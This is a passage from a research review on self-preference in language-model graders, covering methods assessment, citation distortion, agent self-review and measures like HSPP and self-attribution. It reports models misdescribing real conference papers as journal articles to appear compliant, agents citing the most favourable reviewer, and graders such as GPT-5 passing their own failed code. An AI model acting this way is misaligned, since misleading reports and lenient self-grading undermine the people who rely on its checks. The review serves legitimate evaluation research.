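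Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment*, measured this difference on 180 psychology and psychiatry papers. The papers used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step, such as whether therapy improves mood by improving sleep. Experts had answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each paper and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and GPT-5 answered the same questions.

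GPT-5 and o3 were right 87.5% of the time, close to the individual experts' average of 88.8% before discussion, though the best expert reached 97.7%. The models did best on features that papers state outright. For example, all four models were 95–97% accurate in judging whether the researchers had randomised the exposure (the supposed cause).

Models did much worse at judging whether a paper had tested its assumptions with a sensitivity analysis. In mediation analysis, this means checking whether the conclusion would still hold if, say, an unmeasured factor affected both sleep and mood. One paper described "sensitivity analyses" that only tried different cut-off scores for counting someone as a case. Models credited it with testing its causal assumptions, apparently because it used the term "sensitivity analyses".

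Models made the same error about the order of events. One paper admitted that its authors had measured two variables at the same time, so a longitudinal study would have to establish their "temporal sequencing". Models credited the paper with having established the sequence because the term appeared in its description of this flaw.

In most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe, the models were too lenient and credited papers with safeguards that weren't there. This is worrying if models are to filter their own outputs. A model that writes 20 study proposals has learned the vocabulary of rigour and is likely to use it, so its proposals may contain the words that lead a grader to pass them. The study didn't test this, because people wrote all the papers.

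A July 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, describes a similar split in earlier work. Models exceeded 85% accuracy with a modified version of the original Cochrane tool that relies on finding explicit text, but in another study accuracy on individual parts of RoB 2 fell as low as 57%. The split isn't perfectly clean, since the GPT-4 tool was also far too lenient on a reported feature, whether two people selected the studies. Obvious features can also mislead models, as when GPT-5 inferred randomisation from the phrase "In two experiments" in a study that had not randomly assigned anyone.

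### Changing the item to fit the standard

A model can also make an item appear to meet a criterion by misdescribing it. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics. The task was deliberately difficult because much of the field's best-known work appears at conferences. The models couldn't search the web and had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. Niimi's team then looked up all 250 references from each run.

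| Outcome | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| Real paper, misdescribed as a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| No such paper | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |

When the models did little or no reasoning before answering, they mostly ignored the restriction and cited conference papers and preprints, often accurately. With more reasoning, they broke the restriction openly far less often but misdescribed about twice as many real papers. One model attributed a paper from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, to an IEEE journal and invented a volume and page numbers. The rate of wholly invented papers also rose, though only Gemini's increase was statistically significant.

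Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. The totals support this, but the models also found many more real journal articles with reasoning. Assuming that the invented papers all looked like journal articles, about half of GPT-5.2's apparently compliant references were false without reasoning, and a quarter were false with it. For Gemini, the share fell only slightly, from 38% to 34%. A reader who sees only references that look compliant is therefore no worse off with reasoning, but still can't trust them.

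This test asked models to write a list rather than filter one, and the prompt gave them no way to indicate that they had run out of suitable articles, so it doesn't show that a model would alter an existing proposal to help it pass. The result is still a reason to compare the items a filter keeps with the originals, especially if the filter rewrites or summarises them.

### Agents that rejected their own papers

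In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test of judgment about research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

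The two papers scored 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") out of 6. The reviewers objected to arbitrary choices of data and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting when a model's accuracy drops on new data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method could.

Each agent could send its draft paper to a subagent, a separate instance that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Over many rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. When the agents first reported that they had finished, they disclosed that their own verdict was "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. In a second run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected its own drafts when it reviewed them.

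The self-reviews were still milder than the experts' verdicts, mostly "Weak Reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. Some of that gap may come from the experts, who knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The final self-reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms. An expert complained that one paper's personality traits looked hand-picked, and the self-review had called the same traits "the friendliest possible case". But that self-review listed serious problems beside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research.

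The agents were more lenient in how they used other reviewers' opinions. They had access to three outside AI reviewing tools, and the most generous, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although their own and the other outside reviews were much less favourable.

These results are evidence that models don't always approve their own research. But they don't show that the reviewer could tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. That is a realistic possibility, since the AI Scientist's reviewing module was harsh on human-written papers too. It would have been useful to give the same reviewer the human-written papers on the same two questions.

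## Are models more lenient towards their own work?

Even if the reviewer had also scored the human-written papers, the comparison couldn't have shown whether it favoured its own work, because higher scores for the agents' papers might have meant that they were better. The same problem affects any comparison between a model's verdicts on its own work and its verdicts on others' work. It gets worse as models improve, because a strong model will often be right to rank its own work first. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the grader.

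### Separating self-preference from quality

Other graders can provide such a measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had two models answer the same requests and then asked each model to choose the better answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's choices alone would suggest a small bias in its own favor.

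The DBG score is the grader's figure minus the panel's, which here is −2.2 percentage points. (The name stands for the difference between the biased grader and the "gold", or reference, one.) In theory,

DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)],

where δ is how much better the grader's own answer really is, *b* is its bias towards that answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A given bias produces a smaller score when the answers differ a lot in quality. With *b* = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 2 points if the grader's answer is far better (δ = 3). The panel is also a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

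A more serious weakness is that a confused grader can look like a biased one. Suppose that a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time. If the model chooses by flipping a coin, it awards itself half the wins and gets a DBG score of 42 points without favouring its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, scored 41.7 points.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to a source text. The same nine models then scored all the answers, and the researchers fitted a regression to the results. In simplified form, it is

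grader's score = grader's usual leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer comes from a related model).

Here β measures how closely the grader follows the human scores, and γ is the self-preference. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the grader has no general leniency. If people score the grader's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the grader gives 0.65 to its own and 0.4 to the other.

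GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Llama 3 8B marked itself down, especially on faithfulness. The effects were small, but they could change a ranking because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 0.02, roughly the size of the bias. The method's main weakness is that γ includes any preference a grader has that people don't share. If a model scores bulleted lists higher than people do and also writes a lot of them, the regression will count that as self-preference.

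Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to tell whether a model is right to prefer its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 open models maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers measured bias using only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that solved more problems were also better graders, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

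Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 such comparisons, and its own answer is wrong in 40. It chooses its own answer in 34 of those 40 (about 86%) and in nearly all of the other 960. Of the 994 or so times it prefers its own answer, only 34 are mistakes.

The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have chosen *someone else's* wrong answer.

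### Comparing error rates on failed work

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) made that comparison for graders that use rubrics. Twelve models each did the tasks, then graded all 12 models' work one criterion at a time, answering only whether the work met the criterion. The prompt didn't say which model had done the work.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the researchers turned each of 5,685 tests into a pass-or-fail criterion for the code. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, many of them matters of opinion. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five of the models.

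The researchers then looked only at criteria that the work had failed and calculated

HSPP ratio = (share of its own failures that the grader passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

HSPP stands for "harmful self-preference propensity", the name Chen, Wei and colleagues had given to figures like the 86%. Each share is 1 − TNR, measured on one model's work. "Unrelated" excludes models from the grader's own family, because graders may favour those too.

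Suppose a grader and three unrelated models have each written 12 flawed proposals. The grader passes 9 of its own (75%) and 4, 6 and 8 of the others' (50% on average). Its ratio is 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5, so it is 50% more likely to pass its own flawed proposals than the others'. A grader that passes all 48 proposals has a ratio of 1, even though it is as lenient as possible.

On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, passed 141 of its own 143 failed responses and 96% of unrelated models' failed responses, a ratio of 1.03. A low ratio is therefore not evidence that a model can filter its own work.

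Here are the results for seven of the 12 graders:

| Grader | Own failures passed, LiveCodeBench | Unrelated models' failures passed, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
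| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 graders had ratios significantly above 1 and none had a ratio significantly below. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the difference was significant only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. On HealthBench, six ratios were significantly above 1 and four were significantly below, including Llama 4 Maverick's at 0.71. Qwen 3 235B favoured itself on two benchmarks and showed no sign of it on the third. Self-preference seems to depend on the task as well as the model, so a ratio measured on code may not apply to research proposals.

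Of the three, HealthBench is the closest to judging rigour, because many of its criteria require an opinion. GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its usual scoring of other models would predict, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points. These figures depend on the votes of five models, which may share a grader's blind spots. When the researchers removed models in each grader's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26, while Maverick's barely changed. The original vote had apparently understated self-preference in OpenAI's models.

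### How GPT-5 reached a ratio of 20

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It also had by far the largest ratio, which is possible because the ratio depends on a small part of the data. GPT-5's code failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly graded 128 of those as passes. It gave nearly 70,000 verdicts, so those 128 mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

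The published counts also imply that in roughly three quarters of its mistakes, GPT-5 rejected code that worked. It was a strict grader overall but was more lenient towards its own code and, to a lesser extent, towards code by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model.

The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 was so strict with unrelated models' code. It passed only 1.9% of their failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 16.6%. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures, not much more than the 30% Sonnet passed of its own. If GPT-5 had passed 4% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio would have been about 10, even if it had judged its own code the same way.

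The ranking changes if we subtract the two rates instead of dividing them. GPT-5 still comes first of the seven models, with a gap of 36 percentage points, but Llama 4 Maverick comes second with 20 points, ahead of gpt-oss-120b with 17, even though Maverick's ratio is less than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's. For someone who has to deal with the errors, how often a model lets its own failures through matters more than either comparison. Maverick let through 78% of its own failed tests, about twice GPT-5's rate.

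On IFEval, the sample is too small for the ratio to mean much. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and wrongly marked 7 of them as passed, giving a ratio of 1.47 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Two fewer of these mistakes would have lowered the ratio to 1.05.

Pombal and colleagues write in their abstract that graders can be "more than 50% more likely" to pass a failure when it is their own, which means a ratio above 1.5. This is true, since six graders exceeded 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, but it badly understates the result for GPT-5, whose ratio of 20.15 means 1,915% more likely. It would overstate the results on IFEval, where no grader reached 1.5.

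### Choosing, scoring and ticking boxes

Self-preference also depends on how the grader is asked to judge. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues compared choosing the better of two answers, giving one answer an overall score, and using a rubric. Self-preference was clearly strongest when the grader chose between two answers, and was about equal for the other two methods. Presenting one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than presenting them all together, which is a small reason not to give each criterion its own prompt.

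The researchers suggest that a model may recognise its own answer more easily when another model's answer is beside it. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it. They also left out GPT-5 and the two Claude models to save money, so the comparison didn't include the grader with the largest ratio.

A model's choice between two answers can also depend on their order. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus) and found that more than 45% of their verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped. Researchers usually ask in both orders to cancel out this effect.

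When a model filters its own outputs, it normally judges each candidate against a standard rather than comparing candidates with each other. Evidence from paired choices therefore probably exaggerates how much self-preference to expect in the 20-proposal example. A request such as "keep the best five" does make the proposals compete, but they are all the model's own, so self-preference gives it no reason to keep one over another. Self-preference would affect that choice only if the list also included other people's proposals.

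### The sceptical case

A model that got a question wrong is a poor judge of answers to that question. If it didn't know how to solve the problem, it may choose its own wrong answer for the same reason it would choose anyone else's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by replacing the grader's own answer with another model's. They used cases in which the grader's answer was wrong, or worse than the alternative, and chose a replacement that had also lost to the same alternative. They then compared how much probability the grader gave to the losing answer in each version, and counted only the excess for its own answer as self-preference.

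They repeated four earlier studies in this way, including those of both Chen groups, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the grader's own answers. These examples show how widely the results varied (the middle column is the first minus the last):

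| Grader and task | Probability given to its own losing answer | Probability given to another model's losing answer | Excess for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, everyday requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
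| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B behaves like the coin-flipper described earlier, and its high DBG score of 41.7 points came from confusion. Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of only 2.6 points on the same kind of request, yet it gave its own losing answers twice as much probability as other models' losing answers. The two measures differ somewhat, because the DBG score covers every comparison and the swap test covers only those the grader should lose. Still, anyone who used DBG scores to pick the less self-preferring of these two graders would have wrongly picked Qwen2.5-32B.

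The results behind the 10.4% average also varied with model size. Small models tended to lose all their apparent self-preference, while larger ones often kept a good part of it. On the maths problems, the average reduction was 99%, but that average includes models whose preference reversed. For Qwen2.5-72B the reduction was 63%, although that estimate is based on only 20 wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues say they don't dispute that self-preference exists, only how much of it earlier work had measured. Nearly all their graders date from 2024 or earlier, and all of them chose between two answers, so the 10.4% shouldn't be applied to current models using rubrics.

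The swap can mislead because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. The substitutes for GPT-4's news summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. Some of these summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. If so, GPT-4 was right to rate them higher, and the swap subtracted too much. However, the researchers found that the substitutes' overall win rates closely tracked the graders' own. Two stricter ways of choosing substitutes, one of which required the same wrong answer, also gave consistent results.

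*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a newer study, supports the sceptics with a different method. It had ten models rate selections that they and the others had made, so it is relevant to filtering items that a model chose but didn't write. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections well above the rest, by the largest margin of any model, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After allowing for how good the selections were, the study found no significant self-preference on any of the qualities it rated. *Eval-Pair Matrix* had likewise found that graders caught errors in their own answers about as well as in other models' answers.

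A group of models can show no self-preference on average even when some of them are biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports substantial variation between graders. Pombal and colleagues also got a null result when they pooled all 12 graders on HealthBench, and they attribute it partly to models that favour themselves cancelling out models that mark themselves down. In the same data, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71.

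### Does GPT-5's result survive the objection?

The sceptics' argument applies to GPT-5 in a slightly different form. A strong programmer's mistakes are subtler than a weak programmer's, and so harder to catch. If GPT-5 passes more of its own failures, perhaps any grader would too.

Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's failures were harder to judge than Gemma 3 4B's. They measured how hard a piece of code was to judge by how accurately all 12 graders had judged it. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in code on which the graders averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. They then recalculated the ratios within groups of code that were similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to about 14 in the two groups where the graders averaged between 50% and 70%, and to 7 where they averaged between 70% and 80%. In the next group, where the code was easier to judge,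 GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

The explanation fits gpt-oss-120b better. Its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the 50–60% group and 1.98 in the 60–70% group, and neither was significantly above 1, though the ratio was higher in some other groups.

They also ran an experiment similar to Roytburg's swap, comparing GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time and keeping only the tests that both models had failed.

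| GPT-5 compared with | Tests that both failed | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 221 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 247 | 12.3 | 6.5 to 39.0 |

The intervals are wide, but none comes near 1. These results are the best evidence so far that a strong model can be more lenient towards its own failures, even when the comparison uses the same tests. They also suggest that the headline ratio of 20 is inflated and that 5 to 12 is a fairer estimate of the effect on this benchmark.

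One innocent explanation remains, which is that GPT-5 may repeat its own mistakes when it grades. Suppose that it misreads a problem and writes code that solves the wrong one. When it grades that code, it may misread the problem again and approve the code, while rejecting Claude's code, which fails the same test because of a different mistake. GPT-5 wouldn't need to recognise or favour its own work for this to happen. Roytburg's stricter swap, in which both models had given the same wrong answer, comes closer to ruling this out, but nobody seems to have tried it on GPT-5. Approving the code because of a repeated misreading would still count as self-preference, which doesn't depend on the cause. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's identity wouldn't help a model that makes the same misreading twice.

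### Measuring it in a particular filter

To find out whether a model favours its own proposals, a researcher can extend the test with planted failures to include flawed proposals from both that model and an unrelated one. Both groups would contain the same kinds of defect, and the researcher would compare how many from each group the model accepts.

This comparison requires many flawed proposals. If the model passes 9 of its own 12 and 6 of the other model's 12, the ratio is 1.5, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time if the model were equally lenient towards both. If the true rates are 75% and 50%, the researcher needs roughly 58 flawed proposals from each source for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming independent verdicts. Detecting leniency without comparing sources takes far fewer, so it makes sense to test for that first. A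 model that passes 75% of its own flawed proposals needs to be replaced or given better instructions, whether or not it is equally lenient towards another model's.

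## Does the leniency come from the text, a label or the conversation?

In the 20-proposal example, the model wrote the proposals, the researcher may refer to them as the model's own, and they appear in one of its earlier turns. Each of these could make the model more lenient, and each calls for a different experiment.

If the leniency comes from the text, graders should favour writing that is familiar to them even when they aren't told who wrote it. Researchers test the effect of a label by changing only what they say about an item's author. They test the effect of the conversation by moving the same item from a user turn to an assistant turn, without saying anything about the author.

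### Familiar text

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model generates mostly tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity under that model.

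In a paper first released in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that this is what self-preference really is. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. (People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so some of its losses may have been close calls.)

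The researchers then took six older open models and sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Favouring low-perplexity answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since good writing may be easier to predict, but four of the six models favoured them more strongly than people did. For those four, the preference was about the same whether or not the grader had written one of the answers. That is what we'd expect if graders favour their own text because it is familiar.

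However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured. They also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose choices depended on perplexity more than people's did, but had no human ratings of answers these models wrote. The explanation therefore rests mostly on weak models from 2023.

Later work supports part of this explanation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Stureborg and colleagues, in which graders also gave higher scores to low-perplexity text. But perplexity doesn't seem to explain most of what graders prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had M-Prometheus-14B, an open model, choose between answers in different languages. The model's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. The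 model also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Pombal and colleagues ran the most relevant test, calculating perplexities for the nine open models among their 12 graders. For each grader, they looked at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most familiar text, where most of its own work falls. If familiarity explained all the self-preference, the HSPP ratio (the rate at which a grader passes its own failures divided by the rate for unrelated models' failures) should fall to about 1 in this group. It was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation for code. But a quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and a grader's own work may still have been the most familiar within it.

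### Recognising its own work

A model might also recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. When GPT-4 saw one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, it identified its own 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

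Panickssery and his co-authors acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries' quality, so real differences in quality may explain some of the preference. Roytburg and colleagues find this weakness in early studies generally. Recognition was also harder when the models saw one summary at a time, as they would in most filters. Only GPT-4 could then distinguish its own summaries to any real extent, and it was strongly biased against saying that it had written any summary.

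More recently, Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code that a grader correctly identified as its own, but 0.72 for its own code that it didn't recognise. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and slight on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). These results fit the recognition explanation, but judging code to be correct could instead make a model more likely to identify it as its own.

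These tests left out GPT-5, which had the largest ratio on LiveCodeBench. But neither a label nor the conversation can explain that result, because GPT-5 judged all the code with the same prompt, which didn't name the author. The cause must be something in the code, whether GPT-5 finds it familiar, recognizes it as its own or misreads the problem the same way again.

### A label on the same item

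Panickssery and colleagues also tried labelling the two summaries with their sources and then swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled as theirs. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) isolates the label much better. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences that someone else had written. The models then rated each other's selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Since the models hadn't written the sentences, their own style couldn't affect the ratings.

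For the label test, the researchers paired the grader's own selections with selections by other models that it had rated about equally when it didn't know the source. The grader then rated every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", one of which was false. This produced 4,800 ratings.

The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher on average than the "another" label. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points), and a false label worked about as well as a true one. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.65 points and came about in different ways. These are five of them, compared with their ratings when there was no label:

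| Grader | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.5 didn't raise scores for its own selections, but it lowered scores for anything attributed to another model. Averaged over all ten graders, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "another" label lowered them by about 0.28. Most of the gap between the two labels therefore comes from marking down other models' work.

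The researchers argue that familiarity can't explain this, because changing a selection's label doesn't make it more familiar. That seems right. They also argue that familiarity should have produced self-preference when there were no labels, since each model had recognisable habits of selection. This is less convincing, because perplexity depends on the wording and every model chose from the same person's sentences. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model reads its own prose.

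A second label test in the same paper used research proposals, which are much closer to the 20-proposal example. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style, and the graders scored them from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points relative to the "another" label. It raised novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, had no significant effect on expected effectiveness, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Feasibility is arguably the closest of these to methodological rigour, so there is little reason to think the "own" label alone would make a model pass 12 badly designed studies.

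### The model's own turn

Even if nobody tells a model that it wrote a text, it can learn this from the text's place in its part of the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that check each solution. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve. A model then wrote a patch (a change to the code) for each and rated the patch's correctness on a scale up to 10.

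The model rated the patch in one of three settings. In the first, the patch appeared in a user turn in a new conversation, with no author given. In the second, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it would misorder about 1 in 100 such pairs in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated a patch straight after writing it.

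The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of incorrect patches more than its ratings of correct ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The uneven increase is especially harmful in a filter, because the patches that gain most are the ones it should reject.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that no grader in the customer-service study described earlier scored above 0.640 at recognising completed tasks. Perhaps the failed patches were obviously broken when GPT-5 reviewed them afresh. With subtler mistakes, the baseline would probably be lower, and the conversation might have a different effect.

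To test whether the turn format alone makes graders more lenient, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches presented in Claude's own turn, as though Claude had written them. The AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across other pairs of models, too, ratings rose mostly when the grader had written the patch. This suggests that the leniency depends on both the conversation and the text, since putting a patch in the grader's own turn has a large effect mainly when the grader wrote it.

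Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment in people, who tend to defend choices they have already made. Familiarity may still play some part, because perplexity depends on the preceding text. A patch may have lower perplexity for the model that wrote it when it appears in an assistant turn, where that model would have written it. The perplexity of another model's patch might not fall in the same way.

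A model's commitment to its earlier answer is easier to see when there is almost no text to recognise. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and had it answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". With the answer visible and no advice either way, it never changed. Some of the changes were random variation between answers, but seeing its earlier choice made the model more likely to repeat it.

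The same thing may happen when a model filters papers it found in a search. In multiple-choice tests, Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option, pick one, and rate them all again. The models tended to raise their rating of the option they had picked, although they hadn't written it. This effect was weaker and less consistent than the one on code.

Not every study finds that the conversation matters. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for errors in code and documents, and a review in a new session was not significantly better than one in the original session. But Song had inserted the errors deliberately, so they weren't Claude's own mistakes.

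### Why the two studies disagree about labels

Khullar and colleagues also tested prompts that explicitly attributed a patch to the grader, attributed it to another model or named no author. This hardly changed the ratings. Each model's averages under the three conditions were usually within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. This seems to contradict the August study, which found a label effect in all ten graders.

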